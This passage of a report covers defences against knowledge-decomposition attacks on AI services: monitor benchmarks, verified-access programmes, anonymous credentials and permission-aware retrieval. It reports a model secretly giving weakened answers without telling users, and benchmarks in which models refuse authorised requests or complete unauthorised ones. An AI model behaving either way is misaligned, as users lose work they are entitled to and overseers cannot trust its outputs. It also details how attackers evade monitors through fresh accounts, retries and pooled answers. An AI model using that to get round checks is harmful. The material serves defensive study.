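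For each task that the provider wants to protect, take the necessary piece with the fewest honest requests. Let D be the total number of honest requests for these pieces, and let B be the average number of honest requests that the monitor blocks during one attack. Stopping every task with probability r costs at least D × r blocked requests, so r can be at most B ÷ D. The lowest possible success rate for the attacker is therefore

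success = max(0, 1 − B ÷ D).

The recipe is the only task here, so D is 10. If the provider is willing to refuse an average of three honest requests per attack, then

success = max(0, 1 − 3 ÷ 10) = 0.7.

The monitor can achieve this by refusing every question about oven times in a random 30 per cent of cases and none in the rest. To reduce the attacker's success to zero, it would have to refuse all ten honest bakers.

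When there are several tasks, a single random draw should decide for all of them. Suppose there are two recipes, whose cheapest pieces have 4 and 6 honest requests, so that D is again 10. An attacker who would be happy with either recipe succeeds 70 per cent of the time if one draw covers both. If the monitor makes a separate draw for each, the attacker gets at least one recipe in

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91 per cent

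of cases, although the monitor blocks the same number of honest requests on average.

The provider can protect the information while refusing few honest users if few of them need one of the pieces, because D is then small. Extra traffic of the same kind doesn't change the share it must refuse. If ten times as many bakers ask about everything, the provider must refuse ten times as many of them for the same protection.

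### Building the test

To measure the trade-off, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 artificial programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in a sealed environment. They used nine to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. The attacker's own model was a version of Qwen altered to stop refusing requests. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's model couldn't complete it alone, and the commercial service's answers to the separate pieces combined into a program that passed its tests. Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified.

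The researchers then used models to write requests for the same pieces in innocent settings, and kept those whose answers passed the same tests. The main set contains the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten such requests. These tasks need 365 pieces, which the researchers call operations, and there are 11,393 matched benign requests for them. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests represent unrelated traffic.

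A monitor might do well just by learning how the attacker's model phrases things. To prevent this, the researchers replayed the traffic 64 times, rotating which operation's requests counted as the attacker's. They kept all the text the same and changed only where the answer was sent.

### Honest users with new or familiar accounts

On average, each operation had about 31 matched requests, and the least requested operation in each task had about 22. Over the 91 tasks, D came to 1,998. If every honest user arrived through a fresh account, as the attacker did, stopping every attack would mean refusing

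1,998 ÷ 11,393 = 17.54 per cent

of the matched requests. Protecting only the cheapest quarter of the tasks would take 2.23 per cent. The cost also falls when tasks have pieces in common. With 80 per cent of the operations shared, stopping everything would take 13.41 per cent.

Recognisable honest users make protection much cheaper. Suppose a cookery school asks about oven times every week from the same account, while attackers always use new ones. The provider can refuse an account's first question about oven times and answer its later ones, so the school loses one answer and an attacker who asks once gets nothing. Sun and colleagues simulated this by putting all the honest requests for an operation in one stable group. The monitor then needed to refuse only one honest request for each task:

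91 ÷ 11,393 = 0.80 per cent.

Real services presumably have both regular customers and newcomers. The researchers tested 800 arrangements between the two extremes, spreading the honest requests at random over different numbers of accounts and allowing the monitor to refuse 1 per cent of those requests. The attacker's median success rate was 80 per cent, and the rate was between 36 and 91 per cent in nine-tenths of the arrangements.

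The rule about first requests works by distrusting newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that such distrust is inefficient but necessary in online communities where anyone can easily get a new identity, unless each person gets a free pseudonym that they can't replace.

### Why retries remove the advantage

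A refused attacker can ask again, so to stop someone who will try R times, the monitor has to refuse all R requests. Honest users whom it can't tell apart from the attacker may also try again, so turning one of them away for good takes R refusals instead of one. If the provider limits the share of honest requests it refuses, it can turn away only about 1/R as many people, and the chance of stopping the attacker falls by the same factor.

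Let β be the share of honest requests for the pieces that the monitor refuses, counting repeats, and let d be the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack when each person asks only once. Sun and colleagues' formula is

success = max(0, 1 − β ÷ (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))).

With β at 1 per cent, and d at 17.54 or 0.80 per cent as before, the formula gives these success rates:

| Attempts at each piece | Honest users have fresh accounts | Honest users have stable accounts |
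|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 2 | 97.1 per cent | 37.1 per cent |
| 5 | 98.9 per cent | 74.8 per cent |
| 16 | 99.6 per cent | 92.1 per cent |

Part of this deterioration comes from how the provider counts refusals. If the provider instead limits the share of honest users who never get an answer, a user who is refused five times counts once. Sun and colleagues show that the trade-off then doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

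However, retries still defeat a monitor that makes inconsistent decisions. Suppose the attacker's best way of asking gets each of the recipe's three parts past the monitor half the time. With one attempt at each part, the attacker gets all three in

0.5³ = 12.5 per cent

of cases. With two attempts this rises to 42 per cent, and with five to 91 per cent. The only way to keep it low, however many attempts the attacker makes, is to refuse at least one part every time, and that means refusing every honest baker whose request looks the same.

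The attacker also learns from each decision, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether the person it refused was an attacker. Sun and colleagues simulated 3,072 combinations of conditions. An attacker who always asked in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2 per cent. One who used a standard learning method, and was told only whether the monitor had allowed each request, reached 99.4 per cent. An attacker who knew the odds from the start reached 99.8 per cent.

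### Testing the monitors

Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1 per cent of the matched requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. They set each monitor's thresholds on one group of tasks and tested it on another. These are some of the results for attackers who tried once:

| Monitor | Attack success rate | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
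| TwinGate | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.64 per cent | 0.64 per cent |
| Filter based on word patterns | 94.61 per cent | 1.32 per cent, over the limit |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.88 per cent | 1.42 per cent, over the limit |
| Perfect record shared by all accounts | 0 per cent | 22.34 per cent |
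| Monitor told who pools the answers | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

The running summary was the best practical monitor within the limits, but it stopped fewer than one attack in 40. The monitor that had information on who pooled the answers stopped every attack and refused no honest users.

The perfect record is the most direct test of whether a rule applied to each user separately can work. It identifies the operation in every request without error and refuses any request that would complete a task. When the researchers kept a separate record for each account, every attack succeeded. The attacker used a new account for each piece, so no record contained all the pieces of a task.

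Isak and Dressman propose a practical version of such a record, called Magnet, which lists the harmful components that a user has obtained from the model. It caught 75 per cent of attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a monitor that evaluated each session separately. But they assumed that attackers keep all their sessions under one user ID, and said that splitting the work between accounts would be a straightforward way to evade the system.

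A perfect record shared by all accounts doesn't have this weakness. Once users have collectively received all but one piece, it refuses the last piece to everyone, much like Jessica Staddon's scheme for databases. This stopped every attack but turned away 22.34 per cent of the matched requests. Some of these refusals happened only because later requests were unknown. In a like-for-like comparison, the live record refused 22.35 per cent, while a monitor given every later request in advance would have needed to refuse only 17.12 per cent.

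Most of the practical monitors could recognise what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods had an AUC of at least 0.969 (1 is perfect) when separating requests for the operations from unrelated traffic. They were much worse at telling which of those requests came from the attacker. In a test of 1,381 threshold settings on a separate set of 23 tasks, a monitor at the median setting refused the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched requests.

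Those 23 tasks were unlike the ones used to develop the monitors. Every monitor that stayed within the limits let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed. The running summary cut the success rate to 2.54 per cent, but only by refusing 64.73 per cent of the matched requests. Choosing new thresholds for these tasks helped little. The lowest attack success rates were then 96.29 per cent with 1 per cent of matched requests refused, and 60.25 per cent with 10 per cent refused.

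Another set of replays tested whether the benchmark could register a successful defence. Against attackers who tried each piece once, the word filter cut the success rate to 8.75 per cent and the monitor that matched known operations cut it to zero. When attackers could try each piece a second time, both rates rose to almost 99 per cent.

### Reading the numbers

The figures for practical monitors are less reliable than the theorems. Four of the monitors used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched request began with the same passage of background text, and in 2,488 of the 2,491 used in the main test, the 400 characters ended before the real request began. TwinGate initially read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. When the researchers corrected this, TwinGate still couldn't block anything within the limits, because nearly every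 request closely resembled an earlier one.

A better monitor would probably have stopped more attacks than the running summary did, but perhaps not many more. With honest users on fresh accounts and 1 per cent of matched requests refused, even the ideal monitor leaves the attacker a success rate of about 94 per cent. (That figure is for the least protected task, while the test results are averages.)

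Another limitation is that Sun and colleagues had to decide how honest users arrive, because public collections of chats don't show who pools answers or which accounts share an owner. They also selected tasks for which they could produce at least ten innocent requests for every piece. Some dangerous tasks may need a piece that almost nobody else wants, which would make them easier to protect. In the version of the 23-task test with the fewest matched requests, two monitors within the limits held attackers' success to 40 and 65 per cent on the first attempt. With five attempts, it rose to 84 and 100 per cent.

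All the tasks were small programs, which have functions with clear boundaries and can be tested automatically. The results could be different in biology or chemistry, where laboratory procedures may be harder to divide and an attacker may not be able to tell whether a piece is correct. The results also depend on the versions of DeepSeek's models that the researchers used on 30 July 2026.

Whether a cost of 22 per cent is too high depends on how much of a service's traffic asks for the pieces. In one of the study's replays, such requests made up 0.061 per cent of honest traffic. The shared record refused 25.49 per cent of the matched requests for the 23 separate tasks, which at that share would be

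0.061 per cent × 0.2549 ≈ 0.016 per cent

of all honest requests, or about 155 in every million. A provider might accept that to prevent a catastrophe. But the people it refused would be those whose work needs the information, and the provider would need a complete list of dangerous tasks and near-perfect recognition of their pieces.

### The favourable results

Other tests of monitors gave much better results, mostly because their conditions were easier. Some monitors could see all the requests whose answers the attacker combined. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that each of nine models recognised decomposed attacks better when it read the conversation so far instead of only the latest message, with gains in AUC of 0.033 to 0.089. This result supports using history within a conversation, but the test didn't cover attacks split across separate accounts.

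The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues and TwinGate did compare accounts, but the researchers counted false alarms mainly on unrelated requests. Sun and colleagues published TwinGate four months before the study of unlinkable accounts, which has the same lead author.

The two sets of results seem to conflict on retries. The clustering monitor and TwinGate both keep a record of failed attempts, which makes later ones easier to catch, whereas the theorem about learning assumes that the service is in the same state at every attempt. A real monitor that keeps such a record could therefore be harder to learn from than the theorem suggests. But if an honest request looks the same as the attacker's next attempt, the recorded failures also make the monitor more likely to flag the honest request.

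The assumption that accounts are unlinkable may also overstate what attackers can do. Providers can sometimes link large numbers of accounts, as Anthropic did with those used to copy Claude. But with no defence in place, the attacker in Sun and colleagues' test of the 23 tasks needed an average of only 3.45 requests, each from its own account. Keeping three or four accounts unlinked is much easier than doing so with thousands, though an attacker who paid for them all with the same card would still let the provider link them, which the theorem assumes it cannot do.

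## Access for verified users

A provider can't tell an honest baker from a rival who asks in the same words from their requests alone, but it can find out more about the people who ask. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic unlocked restricted abilities of their models for users whose identity, employer or work they had checked. This approval is the closest thing a chat service has to a security clearance.

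### Refusing dual-use requests by default

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argued for such checks a year earlier. Many requests are *dual-use*, meaning they are harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. A question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher, or it could be one piece of an attempt to hide a virus from the immune system. A filter can use what users write about their purpose, but users can make that up, so Wybitul proposes that the provider check something harder to fake, such as a passport, a job or a licence.

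His scheme has three steps:

1. The provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. For each category, the provider decides what users must prove before they can read answers in it.
3. A *classifier*, a program that sorts text, checks each answer the model produces. If the answer belongs to a category that the user hasn't unlocked, the provider withholds it and tells the user which proof would open it. If the classifier is unsure, the provider can log the exchange and review the answer before sending it.

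Wybitul gives this example for pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

An identity check costs less than $2 per user. He expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

The scheme would hinder knowledge decomposition, because an unverified user couldn't get a piece in a restricted category, however innocent the request looked. The formula that Sun and colleagues derived shows how much this could help. Suppose again that ten honest bakers ask about oven times and the provider is willing to refuse three of them on average, so that the attacker succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If eight of the bakers get verified and the attacker can't, only two honest requests still look like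 the attacker's. D falls from 10 to 2, and

success = max(0, 1 − 3 ÷ 2) = 0.

The provider can now refuse the attacker and both unverified bakers while staying within its limit. The other eight bakers get their answers, but they have to go through the check first.

Wybitul estimated what share of requests would be affected by a deliberately crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens. He used a million conversations with Claude that Anthropic had already grouped by topic, and counted those in topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "infect", "cell" or "neuro". These made up 0.85 per cent of the conversations, compared with 2.98 per cent for biology of any kind. Many questions about cells or nerves have nothing to do with pathogens, so the true share may well be lower. For comparison, he notes that one existing safety filter wrongly refuses around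 0.5 per cent of requests.

But the conversations came only from the free and Pro versions of Claude's chat service. Laboratories that use the model through their own software presumably ask about pathogens more often. Checking one request in 118 is a small burden on the public as a whole, but an unverified microbiologist might run into the check every day.

Wybitul is most confident about verified access for requests that services already refuse, because it gives honest users an option they now lack. Restricting requests that services now answer is harder to justify. His main concern is that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that harmless work needs. If ordinary bakers need A, B and C every day, the provider can't restrict any of them without hindering the bakers. He also expects some people will struggle to get the certificates and classifiers will sometimes put harmless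 answers in restricted categories.

Nobody had tested a classifier for this purpose when he wrote. The most secure way to enforce the categories would be a separate model for each group of users, without the knowledge that group is not allowed to have, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. The alternatives are to filter the answers or to lock each category inside its own part of one model.

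### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme as a pilot in February 2026, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). By then, the company's models could work alone for hours or days, which could help defenders find flaws faster but also created new risks. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI added tiers to the programme in April to reach many more defenders, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview.

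OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red covers advanced security assessments, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy to another device. For organisations, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business before OpenAI makes its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

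Approved users get fewer refusals, though some safeguards remain. Blue, for example, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. Red organisations can also use specialised cyber models, though one of them, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Access is off until an administrator turns it on for chosen people or projects. Members may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test.

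OpenAI's ordinary record-keeping still applies to approved users, and customers who want it to retain nothing must arrange that separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that the company may restrict such arrangements, especially on other firms' platforms, where it knows less about the user and their purpose.

OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Individuals can lose access if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a suitable key, and they must then go through the identity check again.

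### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's tiers

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, had about 50 participants before the company added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The additions included power, water and healthcare companies. Yeni Şafak reports in *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) that each had to meet strict security requirements before joining.

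Anthropic now offers one model under two names. The public gets Claude Fable, and vetted users get Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When a classifier detects a restricted request to Fable, the company sends it to a weaker model from its Opus series. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the redirected tasks include writing *exploits*, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and running tests that involve breaking into systems. Fable 5.1 is still allowed to look for flaws.

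Users get a visible notice when this happens. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with another restriction on Fable 5, under which the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for attackers to find its limits, but honest users may rely on the weakened answers.

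Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens Mythos and reduces the cyber safeguards on some other models. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens | Most users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | 75 |
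| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number. For the Red Team tier, they must carry out background checks on staff and control the devices they use. An in-house team has to name its leader, give evidence of its skill and confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

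Applicants for the Specialized tier must also describe work they can't do in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier without requiring a new application.

By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Staff can review requests that automated systems flag. Some customers are exempt from retention, and a planned system will let others store the data themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it finds activity that breaks its rules.

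### Biology programmes

OpenAI admits only institutions to its biology programme. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission and asks applicants to declare their safeguards against dishonest staff, such as regular access reviews and a named person who oversees access. Institutions must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them. Approved institutions can use OpenAI's main models for work such as developing vaccines and analysing genomes, and can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, a model for advanced life-science research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for select institutions, which OpenAI assesses partly on biosafety and security.

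Anthropic's treatment of biology is close to Wybitul's proposal. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards redirect a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including those about virology, and that working biologists and chemists at first had to use Opus models instead. The company then enrolled the first members of its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government, and researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also made the public filter more precise. The version released with Fable 5.1 blocks 85 per cent fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than the original.

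Approval for cybersecurity does not loosen the biology safeguards. To that extent, the two programmes work like separate compartments.

### Who someone is and what they need

Checking a user's passport lets the provider find out whether two accounts have the same owner and gives investigators a name, but it doesn't reveal why the person wants an answer. Checking an institution gives the provider better grounds for trust, since a laboratory has premises, managers and a reputation, and can dismiss people. This is closer to a clearance, but need-to-know requires a check on the task itself.

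Some of the programmes' rules do depend on the user's task. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, a customer may give access only to staff "with a valid need". Anthropic's Specialized tier is stricter. Applicants must explain what they can't do without it, and only people on the team named in the application can join. Its limit of 25 people is similar to the way American agencies allotted a set number of billets to their compartments.

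Once the provider admits a customer, the customer decides which employees need access, and the provider doesn't match each request to an approved job. This is the loose form of need-to-know, since a tester hired to examine one company's network can ask about techniques that the job doesn't require.

The tiers also don't keep the pieces of a task apart. If A, B and C all belong to one category, a single approval gives the user access to all three. A provider could limit each approval to the categories that a project needs and make it expire when the project ends. But researchers, like the CIA's analysts, can't always know in advance what they will need.

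### Four ways around the check

Verified users could share or sell their access, which Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid. Anthropic lets a security firm use its approval for a client only after a separate application, and the client may receive finished work but can't question the model or read its raw output. Without such a rule, any number of strangers could question the model through one approved account. OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything anyone does with their credentials, without its usual limits on their liability. These penalties matter more to an established firm than losing one account does to a reseller with thousands of fraudulent ones, but they apply only if somebody notices the violation.

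A thief could use a real member's credentials. Physical keys make this harder because a stolen password isn't enough, but they don't protect a computer that a thief takes over after the member has logged in. Anthropic also requires members to replace *API keys*, the codes that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days, but a thief who needs only three answers could easily get them in that time. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense access on 15 December 2026.

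A dishonest insider has genuine credentials and a plausible reason for asking. Background checks reduce this risk but can't remove it, as the CIA found with Aldrich Ames. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, and each user independently had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the model, the chance that at least one would is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

An insider's employer may be better placed than Anthropic to notice suspicious questions, because a manager knows which questions fit a person's job. Under Anthropic's planned storage system, customers will do any human review themselves by default. That should help against one bad employee, but not if the managers are involved.

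Attackers can also turn to downloadable models that rarely refuse, so verification protects only what a restricted model does better. The same limit applies to Anthropic's fallback, which sends flagged requests to a weaker model. This helps if the danger lies in skill, such as writing a difficult exploit, but helps less if it lies in a fact, such as an oven temperature, that the weaker model may know just as well. A request for one piece of a harmful task may also look too ordinary to trigger the classifier.

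### Privacy and unequal access

Verification connects a person's name to everything they ask. Wybitul lists surveillance and leaks among the risks of his scheme, and recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that reveal as little as possible about individuals. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona, not Anthropic, stores the photographs of documents and faces, but Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to handle an appeal. Anthropic does not use the data to train its models, but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal demand.

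A verified user's requests may reveal more about them than their passport does. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says one purpose of the 30-day record is to catch abuse spread over several requests, but warns that governments might gain access to it. A stateful monitor needs that history, so deleting it to protect users would also remove evidence of decomposition.

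The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. There are security reasons for these restrictions, but they can exclude researchers because of their country's laws, which they can't change.

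Small firms and newcomers face other obstacles. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of success. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing cases by hand where people can't get the usual certificates. This would be fairer, but slower and perhaps easier to cheat.

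### Anonymous credentials

Some of the privacy cost is avoidable. An *anonymous credential* lets someone prove a fact about themselves, such as having passed an identity check, without giving their name. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the basic idea in the 1980s. In one version, an issuer checks a person's documents once and makes sure that nobody gets two credentials. The person's device creates a secret number s, and the issuer signs it without learning what it is. To join a service, the device calculates

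pseudonym = F(s, service),

where F is a function whose results look random to anyone without s. The device also supplies a mathematical proof that it used a signed secret, without revealing the secret or the signature.

Each person keeps the same pseudonym at a given service, so they can't open more than one account there. Their pseudonyms differ between services, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect them. The credential could also show that its owner holds a biosafety certificate.

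Another version limits each person to k requests a month. The device attaches a one-time tag to each request:

tag = F(s, service, month, i), with i between 1 and k.

Anyone who makes more than k requests must repeat a tag, and the service will reject the repeated tag. Until then, the service can't link two requests from the same person.

| Method | Does the provider know the name? | Can it link one person's requests? | Can it stop one person from getting A, B and C? |
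|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an identity check | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record |
| One pseudonym per person | No | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a record |
| k one-time tags | No | No | Only if k is less than 3 |

Tags give the most privacy but do little to prevent knowledge decomposition. A limit of two requests a month would make a chat service useless, and a patient stranger would still get the third part the following month. The provider could apply the limit only to sensitive categories, but honest specialists would then be the first to reach it.

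Giving each person a single pseudonym is more promising. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, keeping a perfect record for each account failed because the attacker used a new account for every piece. If each person could have only one account, a system could use that record to refuse the stranger's last request while still answering three honest bakers who each wanted one part. The stranger would then need accomplices or people willing to rent out their credentials, though three or four could often be enough.

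OpenAI and Anthropic instead collect government ID from the individuals they verify. Changing to pseudonyms would require a widely trusted issuer that reliably gives each person only one credential. A long history of questions might still reveal who the user is. The provider would also have no name to give the police, although it could permanently ban a user, who couldn't get another pseudonym.

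## Assistants that answer only from what the user may read

An organisation that gives its staff an assistant already knows who each user is and which files they may open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic must collect this information from strangers. Its secrets are in its documents rather than in a general model's weights. It can therefore control what reaches the model before each answer, much as an agency controls what reaches a member of a compartment.

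### How a search can carry permissions

Many of these assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software splits the organisation's documents into passages and stores an embedding of each one. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages most similar to it and adds them to the model's prompt. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that this search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who may read them. The search will retrieve a confidential list of job cuts for anyone who asks about job cuts.

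To respect permissions, the system needs a few more steps:

1. Each passage keeps the access label of the document it came from.
2. When a user asks a question, the system looks up what that user may read.
3. The search skips every passage outside those permissions.
4. The model receives only the question and the passages that the search found.

Suppose the bakery's three clerks share such an assistant, and the clerk who may read only part A asks about oven times. The model has received nothing from part C, so the secret times won't appear even if the clerk rewords the question, splits it up or opens a hundred sessions. The model might suggest ordinary baking times from its general knowledge, but the clerk could get those from any chat service.

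An organisation can keep a separate index for each group of users instead of labelling passages, an option that *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also describes. This is closer to keeping each compartment's documents in their own locked room, but a document that several groups may read would have to go into each group's index.

Many systems search first and check permissions afterwards. The documentation of OpenFGA, a program for managing permissions, calls this the most common approach. In its example, a search finds three documents for a user called Carl, who may read only one, so the system drops the other two before sending anything to the model. If Carl were allowed to read none of the three, he would get no answer, even if he could read the fourth-best match and it would have helped.

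Late checks also leave more room for leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test in which searching before checking permissions exposed barred text in 86.1 per cent of queries. That figure probably counts text that reached any part of the system before the check, not just text that users read. In another test it cites, leaks between customers fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries when the database itself enforced the permissions.

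Such results depend on correct labels. According to the survey, one design was still vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of its labels were wrong. An AI filter that inferred each user's role instead of using labels scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, lower than the 0.93 to 0.94 scored by a simple fixed filter.

Filtering the finished answer is weaker still. In the survey's own experiment, which used 192 documents, a filter removed any run of eight words copied from a protected source. This stopped long quotations completely, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one model. Only 11 of the 118 studies let the attacker adapt over several questions, and 51 allowed just one question.

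### When the assistant can read more than the user

It is often easier to give the assistant access to everything and tell it to check who is asking. An assistant set up this way can become what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its own rights on someone else's behalf.

*SudoBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about permissions, the two requests in a pair looked identical. The models carried out both in 55.2 per cent of pairs and neither in 34.4 per cent. They handled both correctly in 5.8 per cent, which leaves

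100 − 55.2 − 34.4 − 5.8 = 4.6 per cent

in which they refused the authorised request and carried out the other. The correct decisions were therefore little better than luck.

Giving the models the relevant permissions helped, but they still refused some authorised requests and completed some unauthorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of authorised requests but refused only 32 per cent of unauthorised ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious and completed only 60 per cent of authorised requests. Some refusals cited the sensitivity of data such as personnel records, regardless of whether the user had permission to see it.

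*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents doing office work could apply an access rule correctly, but often didn't recognise that a record was restricted until they had already opened it. A checklist of what to verify first brought every model's score to between 97.2 and 100 per cent on the restricted tasks in a set of 24.

That is a large improvement, but an insider can try more than once. If the remaining 2.8 per cent of cases were leaks and each attempt were independent, 25 attempts would succeed at least once in

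1 − 0.972²⁵ ≈ 51 per cent

of cases. A database that never returns the record doesn't have this problem. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) accordingly recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, and before the system offers the user a choice of matches. If a clerk asks about "the Miller case" and the assistant asks which of two Miller cases they mean, it has already revealed that there are two.

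### The Pentagon's assistants

The US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff to use commercial models, in December 2025. The Marine Corps order *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* (2026) opened it the following month to all Marines, civilian employees and contractors with government equipment. Users can upload documents for the assistant to search, and the platform keeps their chat histories. Users may enter controlled unclassified information, but not classified or health information. The order also barred personal data, although *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an undated guide for Marines from Semper Admin Portal, lists 36 kinds of personal data that are permitted.

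GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than two million people used the platform in one week that September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The platform therefore protects classified information by keeping it on other networks, not by deciding who may ask about it. DW reported that the department made agreements in May with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to put their models on classified networks. Obis (2026) noted in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that it was unclear when the models would be available there.

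On a classified network, the system also has to separate users from one another. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how contractors do this, using the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. Her assistant searches a library containing only documents she may read, then passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers. It can't answer questions about agents in China, because neither her library nor the model's training data includes reports about them. Many such systems delete the questions and answers when the session ends. One supplier, Ask Sage, had 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 government agencies. German's description comes largely from people who sell these systems, and he cites no test of how well the systems keep secrets.

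Training a model on the secret reports themselves would undo the separation. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for these libraries, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The department has nevertheless considered training copies of commercial models on classified data in a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that sharing one such model across the whole department would be risky. Users with different clearances would all be querying the same weights.

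### Answers that combine unclassified sources

Permissions for each document don't solve the problem of the telephone book. Under the usual label rules, an answer compiled from ten unclassified documents is labelled unclassified, even if the documents together reveal something secret. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer sensitive information from fragments that each look harmless, so checking the user's identity before the search isn't enough.

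DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) reports that a Pentagon task force under Navy Captain Xavier Lugo was drafting rules on this problem and helping to develop guidelines for the rest of the government. Lugo gave the example of combining small details about operations until they show where a unit will be and when. He said the problem predated language models, but that their speed and the amount of information available to them made it worse. He also doubted that anyone could trust a secret in a model's answer to be real rather than invented.

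Later guidance deals mainly with what people type into AI systems. A notice from ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or other unapproved networks. It also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information but don't use what a user provides beyond that user's session or a boundary set by the administrator. The notice doesn't cover answers that become sensitive when a model combines its sources. The 2026 notice is the only one on ISOO's published list with AI in its title, and the notice on classification by compilation dates from 2017.

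An organisation could keep a record of what each employee has asked, since every account belongs to a known person. Two colleagues could still pool their answers, as they could with the compartmented documents. Somebody would also have to tell the system which combinations of answers are sensitive.

### Combining several restricted assistants

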